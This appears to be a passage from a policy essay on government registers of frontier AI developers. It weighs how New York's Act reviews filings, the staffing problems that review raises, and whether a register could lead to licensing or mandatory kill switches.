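Filings do little good if nobody reads them, as the SEC's neglect of Enron's annual reports showed. New York's Act requires its office to review incident reports but not the quarterly summaries of internal risk. In November the attorney general's new enforcement unit was still hiring, according to EconoTimes. The volume should be manageable, since twelve developers each filing four summaries and two updates a year would produce 72 documents, or about three every two weeks. Finding staff who can recognise a bad test or an implausible figure will be harder, and a legislature that will not pay for them would do better to ask for fewer documents.

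Opponents of licensing may see a register as the first step towards it, and some supporters agree. Hadfield and colleagues call registration "an important foundational step" where the public wants licences. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sets out a path from notice of a training run to a compulsory risk assessment and eventually to government approval. McKernon and colleagues deny that their register is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing and compulsory off-switches among the rules it could support. Spangler reports that Governor Hochul has already said New York could require a "kill switch".

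Registration of share offerings is still based on disclosure, but the 1996 register of pathogen transfers became a licensing system within six years. A legislature that wants only a register can let officials reject a filing for being incomplete or false, but not because they dislike the model. Any further power would then need a new law. A later legislature could still require licences after a disaster, and could use the register to identify which companies to license.
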